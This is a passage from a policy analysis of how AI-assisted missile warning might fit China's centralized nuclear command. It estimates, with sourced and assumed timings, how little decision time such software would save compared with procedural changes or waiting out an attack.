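The second row shows the case supporters have in mind. Leaders gain four minutes, which they can use to question the evidence, wait for another radar reading or call the other government. The benefit is limited to work that software can speed up. No program can let the radar detect the missile before it rises above the horizon at minute 10.

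The third row shows why explanations matter for speed as well as trust. If the staff have to reconstruct the software's reasoning before they can rely on it, they lose the time it saved. Skipping that step would preserve the four minutes, but the leaders would then be basing their decision on an assessment that nobody in the room had checked.

The fourth row is the clearest case of a deadline moving earlier. Leaders still have ten minutes, but they must decide four minutes sooner, without the radar data that would have arrived in that time. Under such a rule, faster processing would lead to an earlier launch decision based on less evidence, though the rule might look sensible to planners who want to get missiles out of their silos as soon as possible.

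In the last row, an enemy's faster or closer missile takes away more time than the software saves. The software still helps, since the staff's slower comparison would have left only four minutes. But after several rounds of such improvements, both governments could have less time than when they started. Critics may fear this situation most, and a country cannot prevent it just by writing better software.

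The formula doesn't fit cyberattacks well because there may be no missile in flight and no clear deadline. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts in a US-China dialogue warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Faster analysis of satellite images would do little to identify the intruder. The October 2021 article cites the same difficulty as a reason to worry about launch on warning. If an attack could paralyze nuclear systems before anyone knew who was responsible, leaders who planned to fire early would face more pressure to use their weapons.

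Leaders can also gain time by pushing back the deadline for launching. Chinese analysts writing in the *Journal of Intelligence* recommend adding backup networks, tailoring the defense of critical infrastructure and making its layout harder for an enemy to map. If enough missiles and communications could survive a first strike, leaders would not have to launch by minute 25. They could use the minutes saved by software to check the alarm and still retaliate if it were real.

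## How automated warning would fit China's centralized release authority

Very few people in China could use the time that automated warning saves. Cunningham (2019) writes in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* that top military leaders on the CMC and top political leaders on the Politburo Standing Committee must authorize any use of nuclear weapons and any increase in the nuclear forces' alert level. A missile commander who hears of an attack therefore cannot start preparing to launch without their approval.

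It is unclear how many people have to agree to a nuclear launch. Cunningham names the Politburo Standing Committee in one passage and the whole Politburo in another. The Standing Committee is the small group at the head of the Politburo, which has roughly two dozen members. Two dozen people would have trouble joining one telephone call within ten minutes, so early-warning counterstrike would have to depend on far fewer.

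Nuclear planners distinguish between positive control, which means that units will launch when leaders order it, and negative control, which means that they will not launch otherwise. Cunningham finds that Chinese leaders have put negative control first, even when this made their missiles easier to destroy. Launching on warning requires very fast positive control, but warning software would have to fit into a system that China's leaders designed mainly to prevent unauthorized launches.

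### The route of a launch order

The CMC has directly commanded the missile force since 1967, although it commands the other services through regional headquarters. Cunningham thinks a launch order would probably go from the CMC to its joint operations center, then to Rocket Force headquarters in Beijing, a missile base, a brigade, a battalion and finally a launch company.

Rocket Force headquarters can also skip levels and send the order straight to a brigade, battalion or company, which keeps the missiles under command if an attack destroys a base. According to a 2016 publication from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press), the CMC itself might contact launch brigades. Orders can travel by radio, cable, optical fiber and satellite, and officers can deliver them in person if all of these fail.

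What Chinese writers call an "automated" command system mostly automates communication. In October 1985 the missile force tested a computer that could handle Chinese characters and used it to transmit a commander's spoken instructions. By about 1998 every missile unit had the resulting system, which sends orders, combines intelligence and lets distant commanders watch launch preparations on live video. Nothing in Cunningham's account suggests that it uses AI to judge an attack, but it would be a natural place to add such software because it already brings intelligence to commanders.

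In peacetime, an order alone does not make a weapon usable, because the Rocket Force stores warheads apart from missiles. It keeps them in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province and sends them out only when the leadership raises the alert level. China also probably has technical use-controls, devices that prevent a weapon from working without authorization. In the 1990s, Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with such devices but did not get it. Cunningham thinks China developed its own, got help from Russia, or both. Outsiders know very little about how the devices work or how the PLA screens the people who handle the weapons.

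Some of this account is out of date. In 2019 Cunningham expected China to need about another decade to field warning satellites, but several are already in orbit. The U.S. Defense Department believes that China has since loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. If those missiles carry warheads, the depot is no longer a barrier to launching them, and control depends on the codes and procedures that outsiders know least about. The account of who gives the orders is probably less outdated, because it describes a preference that Chinese leaders have held since the 1960s.

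### A commission of two

The CMC had seven members when its current term began in 2022 and now consists of Xi and one general, Vice Chairman Zhang Shengmin. The party promoted him to the Politburo on October 29, 2026, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). He also helps oversee discipline in the armed forces.

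The party purged most of the others. CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reported in August that Zhang Youxia had lost his seat. The authorities had announced investigations of him and Liu Zhenli in January. Liu had headed the Joint Staff Department, which helps the CMC direct operations, so the purge reached the staff who would probably handle a nuclear order. Observers quoted in CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) think acting or unconfirmed officers fill many other senior posts.

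Xi's view would probably have been decisive even on a seven-member commission, because China's constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. The purges have more effect on who could advise Xi or object, and on what would happen if nobody could reach him.

China has not published a line of succession for nuclear orders. Cunningham describes the legal framework as unknown and finds no evidence that leaders have authorized anyone lower down to act if an attack kills them. If Xi were killed, Zhang Shengmin would be the only member left on the Central Military Commission, but that does not show he could order a launch. Cunningham says the commission and the Politburo Standing Committee must both approve, and Xi still appears to be the only person on both, since the Associated Press reported Zhang's promotion to the Politburo but not to the Standing Committee.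 The party's Central Committee chooses the commission's members, but with well over 100 members of its own, it could not replace Xi while missiles were in the air. A secret arrangement may well exist, but without one, killing or isolating Xi could prevent retaliation for hours or days.

### Software that reports to the top

The easiest way to add automation would be to have software assess an attack and send the result to the top leaders, who would still make every decision. This arrangement fits the evidence best. The leaders would give up no authority, and the PLA's Aerospace Force already answers directly to the Central Military Commission (CMC).

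Automated warning would also ease a problem RAND researchers found in Chinese military writing. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, report that the PLA expects new technology and large volumes of battlefield data to place growing demands on human decision makers. Some PLA researchers want to relieve the pressure with mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and lower commanders decide how to reach it. But Beijing strongly prefers to keep control at the top. Software that condensed the data would let a few leaders keep making the decisions without reading everything themselves.

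The danger is that a warning could skip levels of command on its way up, just as an order can on its way down. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the Soviet warning center, judged a satellite alarm to be false and reported a malfunction. Leaders who received only the computer's output would not have had his judgment. Sending an assessment straight to Xi would save the time officers spend checking it, but it would also bypass the people most likely to know that a sensor has recently been unreliable.

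### Preparations that begin before leaders decide

Software could also start preparations at lower levels while the leadership was still deciding. It might wake staff, open backup communications, send mobile launchers out of their garrisons or, at the extreme, start preparing missiles for launch.

The link between warning and alert dates back to at least 2001. According to a study guide published that year by the PLA National Defense University's press and cited by Cunningham, the missile force would go on alert after warning of an imminent attack so that more of it would survive. But top leaders would still order the alert. To make it automatic, they would have to give up that power or approve a list of steps in advance.

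The missile force has three alert levels. The lowest is for peacetime, when missiles and warheads are kept apart. At the second level, units prepare to carry out a launch order, and at the third they are ready to do so. Reserve and rear command posts have staff only at the upper two levels, so an automatic move to the second would help the force survive the loss of its main command posts. An automatic move to the third would leave people little to do except give the final order.

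Many preparations would also take too long if they began only after an enemy launch. In 2014, according to press reports that Cunningham cites, communications units were training to set up a field command network within 30 minutes, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile from the United States to China. Bringing warheads from the depot in Shaanxi to distant brigades would take far longer. An automatic trigger would therefore mainly help missiles that already have warheads and communications, which have the fewest human steps left before launch.

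The strongest sign that the Rocket Force wants to remove delays inside the chain is the praise for the official in its equipment research academy who eliminated security measures. Richter and Tom identify the official as the director of the academy's Second Office and date the report to November 21, 2025, but they do not specify which measures the director eliminated. Removing checks on whether an order was genuine would weaken negative control, while removing cumbersome rules for logging in to a network or handling secret files might have little effect on nuclear safety.

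Either way, the case is not evidence that authority is moving to lower levels, because a faster network delivers the leaders' orders sooner and can strengthen central control. The director also works in equipment research, so the change may have affected a design or test system rather than the procedures of a working missile brigade.

Automatic preparations could also make a false alarm worse. American satellites might detect Chinese launchers leaving their garrisons, and American forces might go on alert. A Chinese program that forecasts political tension could then count that alert as further evidence of an attack. China's leaders would face a crisis that their own software had helped create, while the original alarm was still unconfirmed.

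The only known alert of Chinese nuclear units came in October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union. Lin Biao, who was then Mao's chosen successor and was running the PLA's affairs, ordered it. One history claims that the order explicitly covered the missile force. The Chinese nuclear specialist Wu Riqiang points out that China's missiles could not reach a Soviet city at the time. After half a century, historians still know little about what Lin intended by the alert, so an American officer would have little chance of interpreting an automatic one in ten minutes.

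It is plausible that China automates harmless, reversible preparatory steps such as waking staff, but there is no direct evidence that it does. China is much less likely to automate any step that involves moving or attaching warheads.

### Launch authority given in advance

Leaders could also use pre-delegation, which means authorizing someone else in advance to launch under certain conditions, for example if warning software confirms an attack and nobody in Beijing answers. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, which was meant to let a small crew in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed.

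China has long had part of the equipment. In 1974 it began building a network to detect nuclear explosions, and a PLA glossary lists seismic waves, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic pulses and radiation among the signals used to detect them. But China needed such a network anyway, because a country that plans to retaliate only after absorbing a nuclear attack must be able to tell that one has happened.

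There is strong evidence against China delegating launch authority. Cunningham notes that China kept storing warheads separately from missiles even though technical controls had made this safeguard redundant and it left the force more vulnerable. Leaders who accept that vulnerability to prevent an unauthorized launch are unlikely to let a colonel or a program launch without their approval. Richter and Tom likewise judge that China is unlikely to maintain an automated retaliation system.

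Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues find resistance to delegation even in ordinary military command. They expect the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely, and they describe three ways this could turn out:

- Beijing decides that centralized command cannot work in a modern war and trusts its officers with more authority.
- Senior leaders support the idea but commanders in the middle do not trust their subordinates, so superiors skip levels more often and some units exceed their authority.
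- The party keeps command centralized, and decisions stay slow and inflexible.

Even in the first case, the PLA's micromanagement and its division of authority between commanders and party officials would slow decisions. These findings are about command across the PLA, not nuclear release in particular. But if party leaders hesitate to let a frontline commander choose how to carry out a conventional mission, they should be much more reluctant to delegate a nuclear launch. The middle case is the most worrying for nuclear warning because levels of command are skipped more often and control over what units do is weaker.

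Two developments could still push China toward delegation. One is the tiny size of the CMC, because a force that only one or two people can release is vulnerable to an attack on those people. The other is the submarine fleet. An officer cannot carry an order by hand to a submarine on patrol, and Cunningham writes that this may lead Chinese leaders to consider pre-delegation. But submarines need fast warning less than silos do, because they can wait. Their crews could have instructions to act only after days of silence and clear signs of a nuclear attack on China, so missile-warning software would play little or no part in the decision.

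### When a few leaders see one number

Central control appears to protect well against a machine launching missiles, because a party that does not trust its own generals with the decision has little reason to trust software with it. It also leaves the decision to the people with the broadest view of the situation. Even without understanding radar, Xi could ask why the United States would attack when there was no crisis, and that question can matter more than another reading from the same sensor. As the fusion example showed, the same readings indicate a much lower probability of attack in peacetime than in a crisis.

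The weakness in this argument is that leaders can have the authority to decide without being able to check the warning. If they see only a fused assessment, they may not have access to the separate satellite and radar reports. They could still reject the assessment, but they would have little basis for doing so. People could keep full control of the launch order while depending entirely on one program for the reason to give it. Yuan lists the degree of human control and whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure as separate influences on nuclear use.

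More decision makers would help only if they had different information. Suppose each member of a seven-person commission had an even chance of noticing that something was wrong with a false alarm, and each judged independently. All seven would miss the problem in fewer than one in 100 false alarms, while both members of a two-person commission would miss it in one in four. But if all seven saw only the same fused figure, they might do no better than one person, who would miss it half the time. The purges therefore removed a possible safeguard, but a badly designed display could have removed it even with a full commission.

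Advisers could supply the missing detail if they were willing to speak. An acting officer who has just watched several superiors disappear may hesitate to tell Xi that an expensive warning system is wrong. This is speculation, since no outsider knows how such a conversation would go. The purges could instead lead Xi to distrust what the PLA tells him and ask harder questions.

Chinese leaders could check a warning without relying on their own sensors by telephoning Washington, but centralization also makes that harder. China specialist Carla Freeman, cited by AsiaOne, points out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. According to Freeman, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. In a missile alert, the leaders would have to make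 or take the call themselves in the same few minutes they had to decide whether to retaliate.

Central control thus makes a launch by machine unlikely, but it gives much weaker protection against people ordering a launch because of a machine error. Better design could reduce this second danger without loosening the party's control. The software could show the leadership each sensor's readings separately, and a named officer could be required to argue that the alarm is false.

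### What China has promised

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom describe this as keeping a "human-in-the-loop" in nuclear decision-making, which could suggest a person at every stage. AsiaOne reports a narrower principle that covers only the decision to use the weapons. The endorsement is also a political statement, not a treaty, and one of the two leaders has since left office.

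A year later, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares it with the white papers of 1995 and 2005 and finds that the biggest change is a full chapter on leading security governance in "emerging fields", which include outer space, cyberspace and AI. The chapter shows that Beijing wants to help write international rules for AI, but that is different from accepting a limit on China's own warning system.

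Chinese diplomats have since made broader statements. In June 2026 Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament affairs, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control, AsiaOne reports. Even this wording does not obviously cover warning software, which is not a weapon. In October Shen's successor, Li Chijiang, reaffirmed no first use and criticized American nuclear policy in the UN debate on nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026), which does not mention AI.

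The UN General Assembly also passed resolutions on military AI in late 2025. These are recommendations, so voting for them does not bind a country.

Faulty warning software could cause China to break its no-first-use pledge more easily than any other commitment. If China launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, it would have used them first, even if everyone involved believed they were retaliating. The pledge therefore gives China its own reason to make warning reliable, but it does not specify how reliable warning must be or whether a person or a program should judge the evidence.

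Independent experts have proposed more. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, includes American and Chinese sets of proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to explicitly ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. According to AsiaOne, neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

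Two months later, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) found that governments have readily disavowed letting an algorithm decide on its own to launch, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. If there is no formal commitment on that extreme case, there is even less to restrict AI in the earlier steps. The table applies the 2024 principle to each step in the warning chain.

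| What software might do | Does human control over nuclear use rule it out? | What else might prevent it in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismiss or raise a satellite alarm | No | Doubts about accuracy |
| Combine all sensors into one verdict | No | A two-sensor rule, if China has one |
| Report that an attack is under way | No | Staff who insist on checking first |
| Raise the nuclear alert level | No | The leadership's control over alerts |
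| Recommend a retaliatory strike | No | Leaders' distrust of the software |
| Order the launch | Yes | The leadership's control over use |

The fourth row shows that the principle Xi endorsed in 2024 is weaker than China's reported practice. Cunningham describes a leadership that reserves the power to alert nuclear forces as well as to use them, but Xi and Biden mentioned only use. China could therefore let software put missiles on alert without violating the principle, though this would be a large change from how it has run its forces since the 1960s.

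One of Jiang's proposals is that the two countries agree on what "meaningful human control" is, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. A weak definition would require only that a person give the launch order. A stronger one could require that this person see the satellite and radar evidence separately and have time to question it, which would limit how governments use AI in warning without banning it.

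Such a definition would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count silos in satellite images, but they cannot see what the screens in a Beijing command center show, and a software update could change that overnight. Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons in general. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so rules agreed now could stay relevant for years, and that governments could build on commercial testing standards that are already partly public. Those standards could help the two sides agree on how to test a classifier for false alarms, although neither would probably let the other test its real warning system.

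## How much of the decision window automation would take over

China has not published a timetable for responding to a missile attack, but there are enough public Chinese and American figures to build a rough one and estimate how much time software could save.

### How long the missiles take

Thirty minutes is a reasonable round figure for the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* puts the flight between the United States and Russia at under 30 minutes, and The National Interest's *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack* gives a range of 20 to 30 minutes. A missile on the most efficient path would take about 32 minutes to cover the roughly 10,000 kilometers between the missile fields in Montana and the silos near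 Yumen, in northwestern China.

*Red Phones vs Tridents* (2006) reports that a submarine-launched American Trident missile can also hit any spot on the globe in about 30 minutes. From closer in, it would arrive much sooner. The Lexington Institute's *Non-Nuclear Missile Answers New Targeting Needs* describes a proposed submarine missile that would cover 1,500 nautical miles, or about 2,800 kilometers, in 15 minutes. A submarine in the East China Sea would be about that distance from Yumen. The 15 minutes is the manufacturer's figure, and a physics calculation gives about 14. Thomas Shugart, a former US Navy commander quoted by CNAS (2017), estimated that a Chinese missile fired at American bases in Japan would land 10 to 15 minutes after satellites detected it.

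Fifteen minutes is close to the worst case for the silos. The East China Sea is shallow and China watches it closely, so an American captain might prefer the Philippine Sea. A missile from there would take about 17 minutes.

A missile on a flatter path arrives even sooner. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that the submarine missiles of the time could attack bomber bases on such a path from up to about 2,000 kilometers away, and possibly 3,000. The flight would take about as long as a land-based missile needs to launch, which would leave no time for a decision. They also found that hitting hardened targets would require a maneuvering warhead, so such an attack threatened radars and leaders above ground more than silos.

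### From launch to a decision

The U.S. Department of Defense reports that China's satellites take 90 seconds to detect a launch and three to four minutes to alert a command center. It is unclear whether the three to four minutes start at launch or at detection. The calculation below counts from launch and assumes the same times for a submarine-launched missile.

Radar confirmation of an intercontinental missile takes much longer. A radar beside the target, with the reported range of 4,000 kilometers, would first detect the warhead about 11 minutes before impact, and the curve of the Earth would hide the warhead until about then anyway. A radar in northeastern China is closer to the missile's route over the Arctic and Siberia, so it could detect the warhead about halfway through the flight if its antenna faces the right way. The first American warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice,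 according to the National Security Archive. The United States has warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain, far forward of most potential targets on its own territory, but all of China's known warning radars are in China.

The radar would detect a missile sooner if a submarine launched it near the coast. The missile would rise above the radar's horizon within a few minutes, so radar and satellite reports could arrive at nearly the same time.

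The time Chinese staff take to assess an attack and reach the leaders is unknown. The most detailed public account of this work is an American study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). Congress requested the study to find ways to give the president more time, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research center, conducted it, drawing on 33 interviews. The study describes two checks against false alarms besides the two-sensor rule: human analysts interpret the data and consider the international situation, and officials hold a conference to assess the threat. The unclassified version gives no times for these steps.

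The last step is to send the order and launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the American launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarine missiles. A 1975 RAND report, described in the National Security Archive's *Launch Warning Nuclear Strategy Its Insider Critics* (2019), gives "about seven minutes" from the president's decision until Minuteman missiles reach high altitude. The seven-minute figure is probably the safer one to plan with for land-based missiles, because an explosion above the silo field could destroy a missile that has just taken off.

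Some evidence suggests that China can launch quickly. The Department of Defense reports that in December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. Gorgoń describes a drill in which a brigade launched its missile and dispersed its equipment one minute before the enemy warheads were due. But the brigade had just finished its preparations when the warning arrived, so the drill is weak evidence of how fast an unprepared unit could fire. Neither report gives a time from order to launch.

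| Step | Missile from the United States | Submarine missile from about 2,800 km | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight time | 30 minutes (20–32) | 15 minutes (10–17) | Sourced, except the upper ends, which are calculated |
| Satellite detects launch | By minute 1.5 | By minute 1.5 | Sourced for the first missile, assumed for the second |
| Alert reaches command center | Minute 3–4 | Minute 3–4 | Sourced for the first missile, assumed for the second |
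| Radar detects missile | Minute 15–19 | Minute 2–4 | Calculated from a sourced range and assumed radar positions |
| Staff combine reports, characterize objects and assess attack | 2–4 minutes | 2–4 minutes | Assumed |
| Staff reach and brief leaders | 2–5 minutes | 2–5 minutes | Assumed |
| Order goes out and missiles launch | 2–7 minutes | 2–7 minutes | Sourced for American missiles, assumed for Chinese ones |

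### How many minutes software could save

For a middle estimate, suppose the alert arrives at minute 4, staff need three minutes to assess the attack and three more to reach the leaders, and the launch takes seven. Radar detects the land-based missile at minute 15 and the submarine missile at minute 3. Against the land-based missile, the leaders can begin deciding at minute 21 (15 + 3 + 3) and have to give the order by minute 23 (30 − 7), which leaves them two minutes to decide.

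Suppose that software gets the satellite alert to the command center a minute sooner and cuts the assessment from three minutes to 30 seconds. Both figures are fairly generous guesses. The time needed to reach the leaders stays the same.

| Attack, and what leaders wait for | Window with staff | Window with software | Saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land-based missile, satellite and radar | 2 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
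| Land-based missile, satellite only | 13 minutes | 16.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Submarine missile, satellite and radar | None (2 minutes too late) | 1.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The two-minute window is close to an American estimate in Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, which calculates that a president would have "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), analysts expect there to be less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Chinese window would be nine minutes if every step after the start of the 30-minute flight took the shortest time, but if every step took the longest, the assessment would reach the leaders five minutes too late.

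Using the budget's ranges, software saves about 1.5 to 4.5 minutes. This could matter a great deal against the submarine missile, because it makes an otherwise impossible decision barely possible. But the uncertainty about how long Chinese missiles take to launch is larger than any saving in the table. If they need two minutes instead of seven, every decision window grows by five minutes.

A change of procedure could save as much time. Staff could call the leaders when the satellite alert arrives, while they wait for the radar. For the land-based missile, the leaders would then be on the line before the radar reported, and their decision window would grow from two minutes to five without new software. But they would also get calls about alarms that the radar later ruled out.

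Not waiting for the radar saves the most time in the table, giving leaders 11 more minutes if staff do the assessment. A classifier that seemed reliable enough on satellite data alone could encourage the PLA to make this choice. The PLA could then report that AI had given its leaders 14.5 more minutes (16.5 instead of two), even though most of the gain had come from dropping the radar check.

Chambers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the United States. In a large attack, missile flight time limits the decision time, so "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes." Because the gain is so small, they suggest that the United States could instead prioritize reducing false alarms in its warning system.

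Chambers and colleagues see more promise in what they call pre-tactical warning, which means detecting an enemy's preparations before it launches anything. That might give leaders hours. Software that searches satellite images or intercepted messages for unusual activity could therefore give them much more time than a faster radar classifier. It would also be wrong more often, since an exercise can look like preparation for war. They think this risk is manageable because such a warning should lead to planning and discussion, not a launch.

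### How many judgments would pass to software

Time saved is a poor measure of how much people would hand over to software, so the table divides the work before a launch decision into ten judgments. It assumes that people make or check all ten today, which may not be true in China. The middle column covers software that detects, characterizes and assesses. In the last column, the software also reports directly to leaders and proposes responses.

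| Judgment | Software assesses, staff review | Software reports to the leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the bright spot a rocket? | Software | Software |
| Did the satellite and radar detect the same object? | Software | Software |
| Is it heading for China? | Software | Software |
| What type of missile is it, and which objects are warheads? | Software | Software |
| How large is the attack, and what will it hit? | Software | Software |
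| Who launched it? | Software | Software |
| Could a sensor or computer be wrong? | Staff | Software |
| Does an attack make sense politically? | Staff | Leaders |
| Is the evidence strong enough to call the leaders? | Staff | Software |
| Which responses should the leaders consider? | Staff | Software |

Software makes six of the ten judgments in the middle column and nine in the last. Yet against the land-based missile, automation saves only 2.5 of the 23 minutes before the launch deadline, about a tenth. Sending the assessment straight to the leaders could save a little more, because no officer would have to prepare a briefing, but staff would still need to get the leaders to a screen.

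The percentages are rough, since someone else could divide the work into eight judgments or 15. The judgments also differ in importance. Recognizing that a computer has malfunctioned can prevent a war, while confusing two types of warhead might change nothing. Some of the work, such as calculating where missiles will land, has been automated for decades.

Whatever the exact count, automation can take over judgments without saving time. A program that takes as long as the staff it replaces saves no minutes, but software now makes the judgments that people used to make. A faster network, by contrast, could save time while leaving the interpretation to people. A defense-industry executive quoted by The National Interest describes using cloud computing to let people at separate sites see missile-warning data at the same time, though he was promoting his industry's technology and the article gives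 no figure for the time saved.

The judgments that automation is most likely to replace are also the ones that have worked best. Chambers and colleagues write that officials correctly identified every past false missile warning before it became a decision for the president about using nuclear weapons. Analysts, duty officers and conferences resolved those warnings, and in the last column software does their work. A new program might catch the same errors, but it would have to be shown to do so without help from the people who caught them before.

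Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* (1981), which argued against American proposals to launch on warning, described a system that would give the president or a substitute only a "yes-no" choice. A Chinese leader in the last column would have slightly more choice, including waiting or ordering a smaller response, but would have only one program's account of the attack to rely on.

People could take back some of these judgments with little delay. If software finishes in 30 seconds, an officer could spend the next two minutes checking the satellite and radar results separately. For the land-based missile, this would use most of the 2.5 minutes saved, so leaders would gain almost no time, but the check would be better than the staff could do while also sorting all the data themselves.

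### What software cannot shorten

Software cannot change how fast the enemy's missile flies, when it rises above the radar's horizon, or how fast a Chinese missile's engines burn. It can shorten a briefing, but the leaders still need time to understand it. Chambers and colleagues recommend giving the American president a visual display, already in development in 2019, to complement a voice conference with advisers. They note that the display must be simple enough to guide a choice but detailed enough to show a complicated situation accurately. Those aims conflict most when the leaders have only two minutes to look at the display.

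Faster software also cannot determine whether a warhead is nuclear. *Red Phones vs Tridents* describes a hypothetical case in which a Chinese satellite detects a Trident launch in the Pacific during a dispute over Taiwan. The United States was then considering putting conventional warheads on some of these missiles.

Advance notice of a launch can be more useful than a classifier. The Department of Defense reports that in September 2024, China notified the United States and some other countries before firing an unarmed missile about 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific. American officers therefore did not have to infer the launch's purpose from the plume alone. China did not notify Japan or the Philippines, so their officers would have had less information.

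### Who gets the saved minutes

Leaders can spend the 2.5 minutes deliberating only if the launch deadline stays the same. A fixed response time would bring the deadline forward, as in the earlier example. The time budget suggests that leaders could also lose the minutes if commanders are unsure whether a launch takes two minutes or seven and ask for the order early to be safe. In that case, a realistic test of the launch procedure might give leaders more time than better software would.

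Leaders could also use the extra minutes to reach safety. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time, and point out that extra warning would help a president escape it. It should help leaders in Beijing too, because the city is close to the sea and a submarine-launched missile could arrive there well before land-based missiles reached the silos. The real deadline for Chinese leaders might therefore be the moment they lose contact with their forces. Three minutes might be enough to get them into a shelter, but would be much less useful if they were out of contact on the way.

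American military planners once faced a similar problem and tended to favor speed. According to the National Security Archive, Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, suggested in a 1968 history that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles that might stop American silo missiles from launching. It may have been the best way to protect the missiles, but it was a less obvious way to avoid a mistaken launch, because the submarine threat that made speed attractive also left the least time to check the warning.

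### Waiting out the attack

Speed matters much less if leaders are willing to let the missiles land before they order retaliation. Suppose that China could safely wait until 30 minutes after the expected impact to give the order. Against the land-based missile, leaders who received an assessment at minute 21 would have 39 minutes to decide instead of two. Software would add the same 2.5 minutes, but that would lengthen the window by only about 6 percent.

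Waiting also gives leaders better evidence, because nothing lands at minute 30 if the alarm is false. After a real attack, sensors that detect nuclear explosions can show that the warheads were nuclear and where they went off, which is information no classifier can provide in advance.

James Acton proposed a version of this for the United States in a 2019 Carnegie Endowment commentary. He argued that the pressure to launch under attack creates a risk that a president might fail to respond to a real attack or might respond to a false one. His alternative, "decide under attack," would let the president order a delayed response, which can help with both dangers. Leaders could give the order while they were still alive and able to communicate. They could then cancel it if no warheads arrived, provided the system allowed cancellation.

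If China waited, it would lose whatever the attack destroyed. If each of the 100 or so loaded silos held a missile with one warhead, China could lose about a sixth of its warheads this way. That would be a serious loss, but it probably wouldn't disarm China if the rest survived. Their survival is less certain, because most of them are thought to be in storage in normal times. Waiting would be far safer in a crisis, after China had sent warheads out to its mobile missiles, than in a surprise attack in peacetime.

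Mobile missiles still benefit from early warning, though they do not have to launch on it. Chambers and colleagues make the same distinction for American bombers, which can move away from a threatened base instead of attacking. A Chinese launcher that leaves its garrison 2.5 minutes earlier and drives at 40 kilometers an hour will be about 1.7 kilometers farther away when the warhead lands, which could decide whether it survives.

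Submarines that are already at sea and can reach their targets have the least need for warning. The submarine missile that China tested in July 2026, which Kristensen and colleagues believe was a JL-2, flew more than 7,200 kilometers. That range is enough to hit Alaska or Hawaii from waters near China, but not the continental United States. Kristensen and colleagues also cite a Pentagon estimate that China has replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. China loses less by waiting if its submarines can reach more of the United States from protected waters.

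Chambers and colleagues make a good argument for keeping the option to launch early. An attacker has less reason to attempt a disarming strike if it knows that silo missiles might be launched before its warheads arrive. But a country can keep that option without planning to use it. They describe American policy as keeping the ability to launch on warning without relying on it. China could get the same deterrent benefit while intending to wait in all but the most extreme cases, because its opponent could not be sure that it would wait.

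According to the same study, a massive attack on American nuclear forces is the least likely of the extreme cases it considers. In its assessment, limited nuclear use in a regional war is more likely and would give a president hours or days to respond. A limited nuclear attack on a Chinese base during a war over Taiwan might also give Beijing that much time. In those cases, a minute saved by a classifier would matter little compared with good information about the enemy's intentions.

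Few people in China can release its nuclear weapons, and it has published no line of succession, so the hardest part of waiting may be keeping its leaders alive and in contact. Chambers and colleagues recommend making American command systems survivable so that a president never feels forced to launch before losing contact. If Beijing wants more time to decide, protected communications and a reliable successor could give it hours, compared with the few minutes it could gain from faster software.
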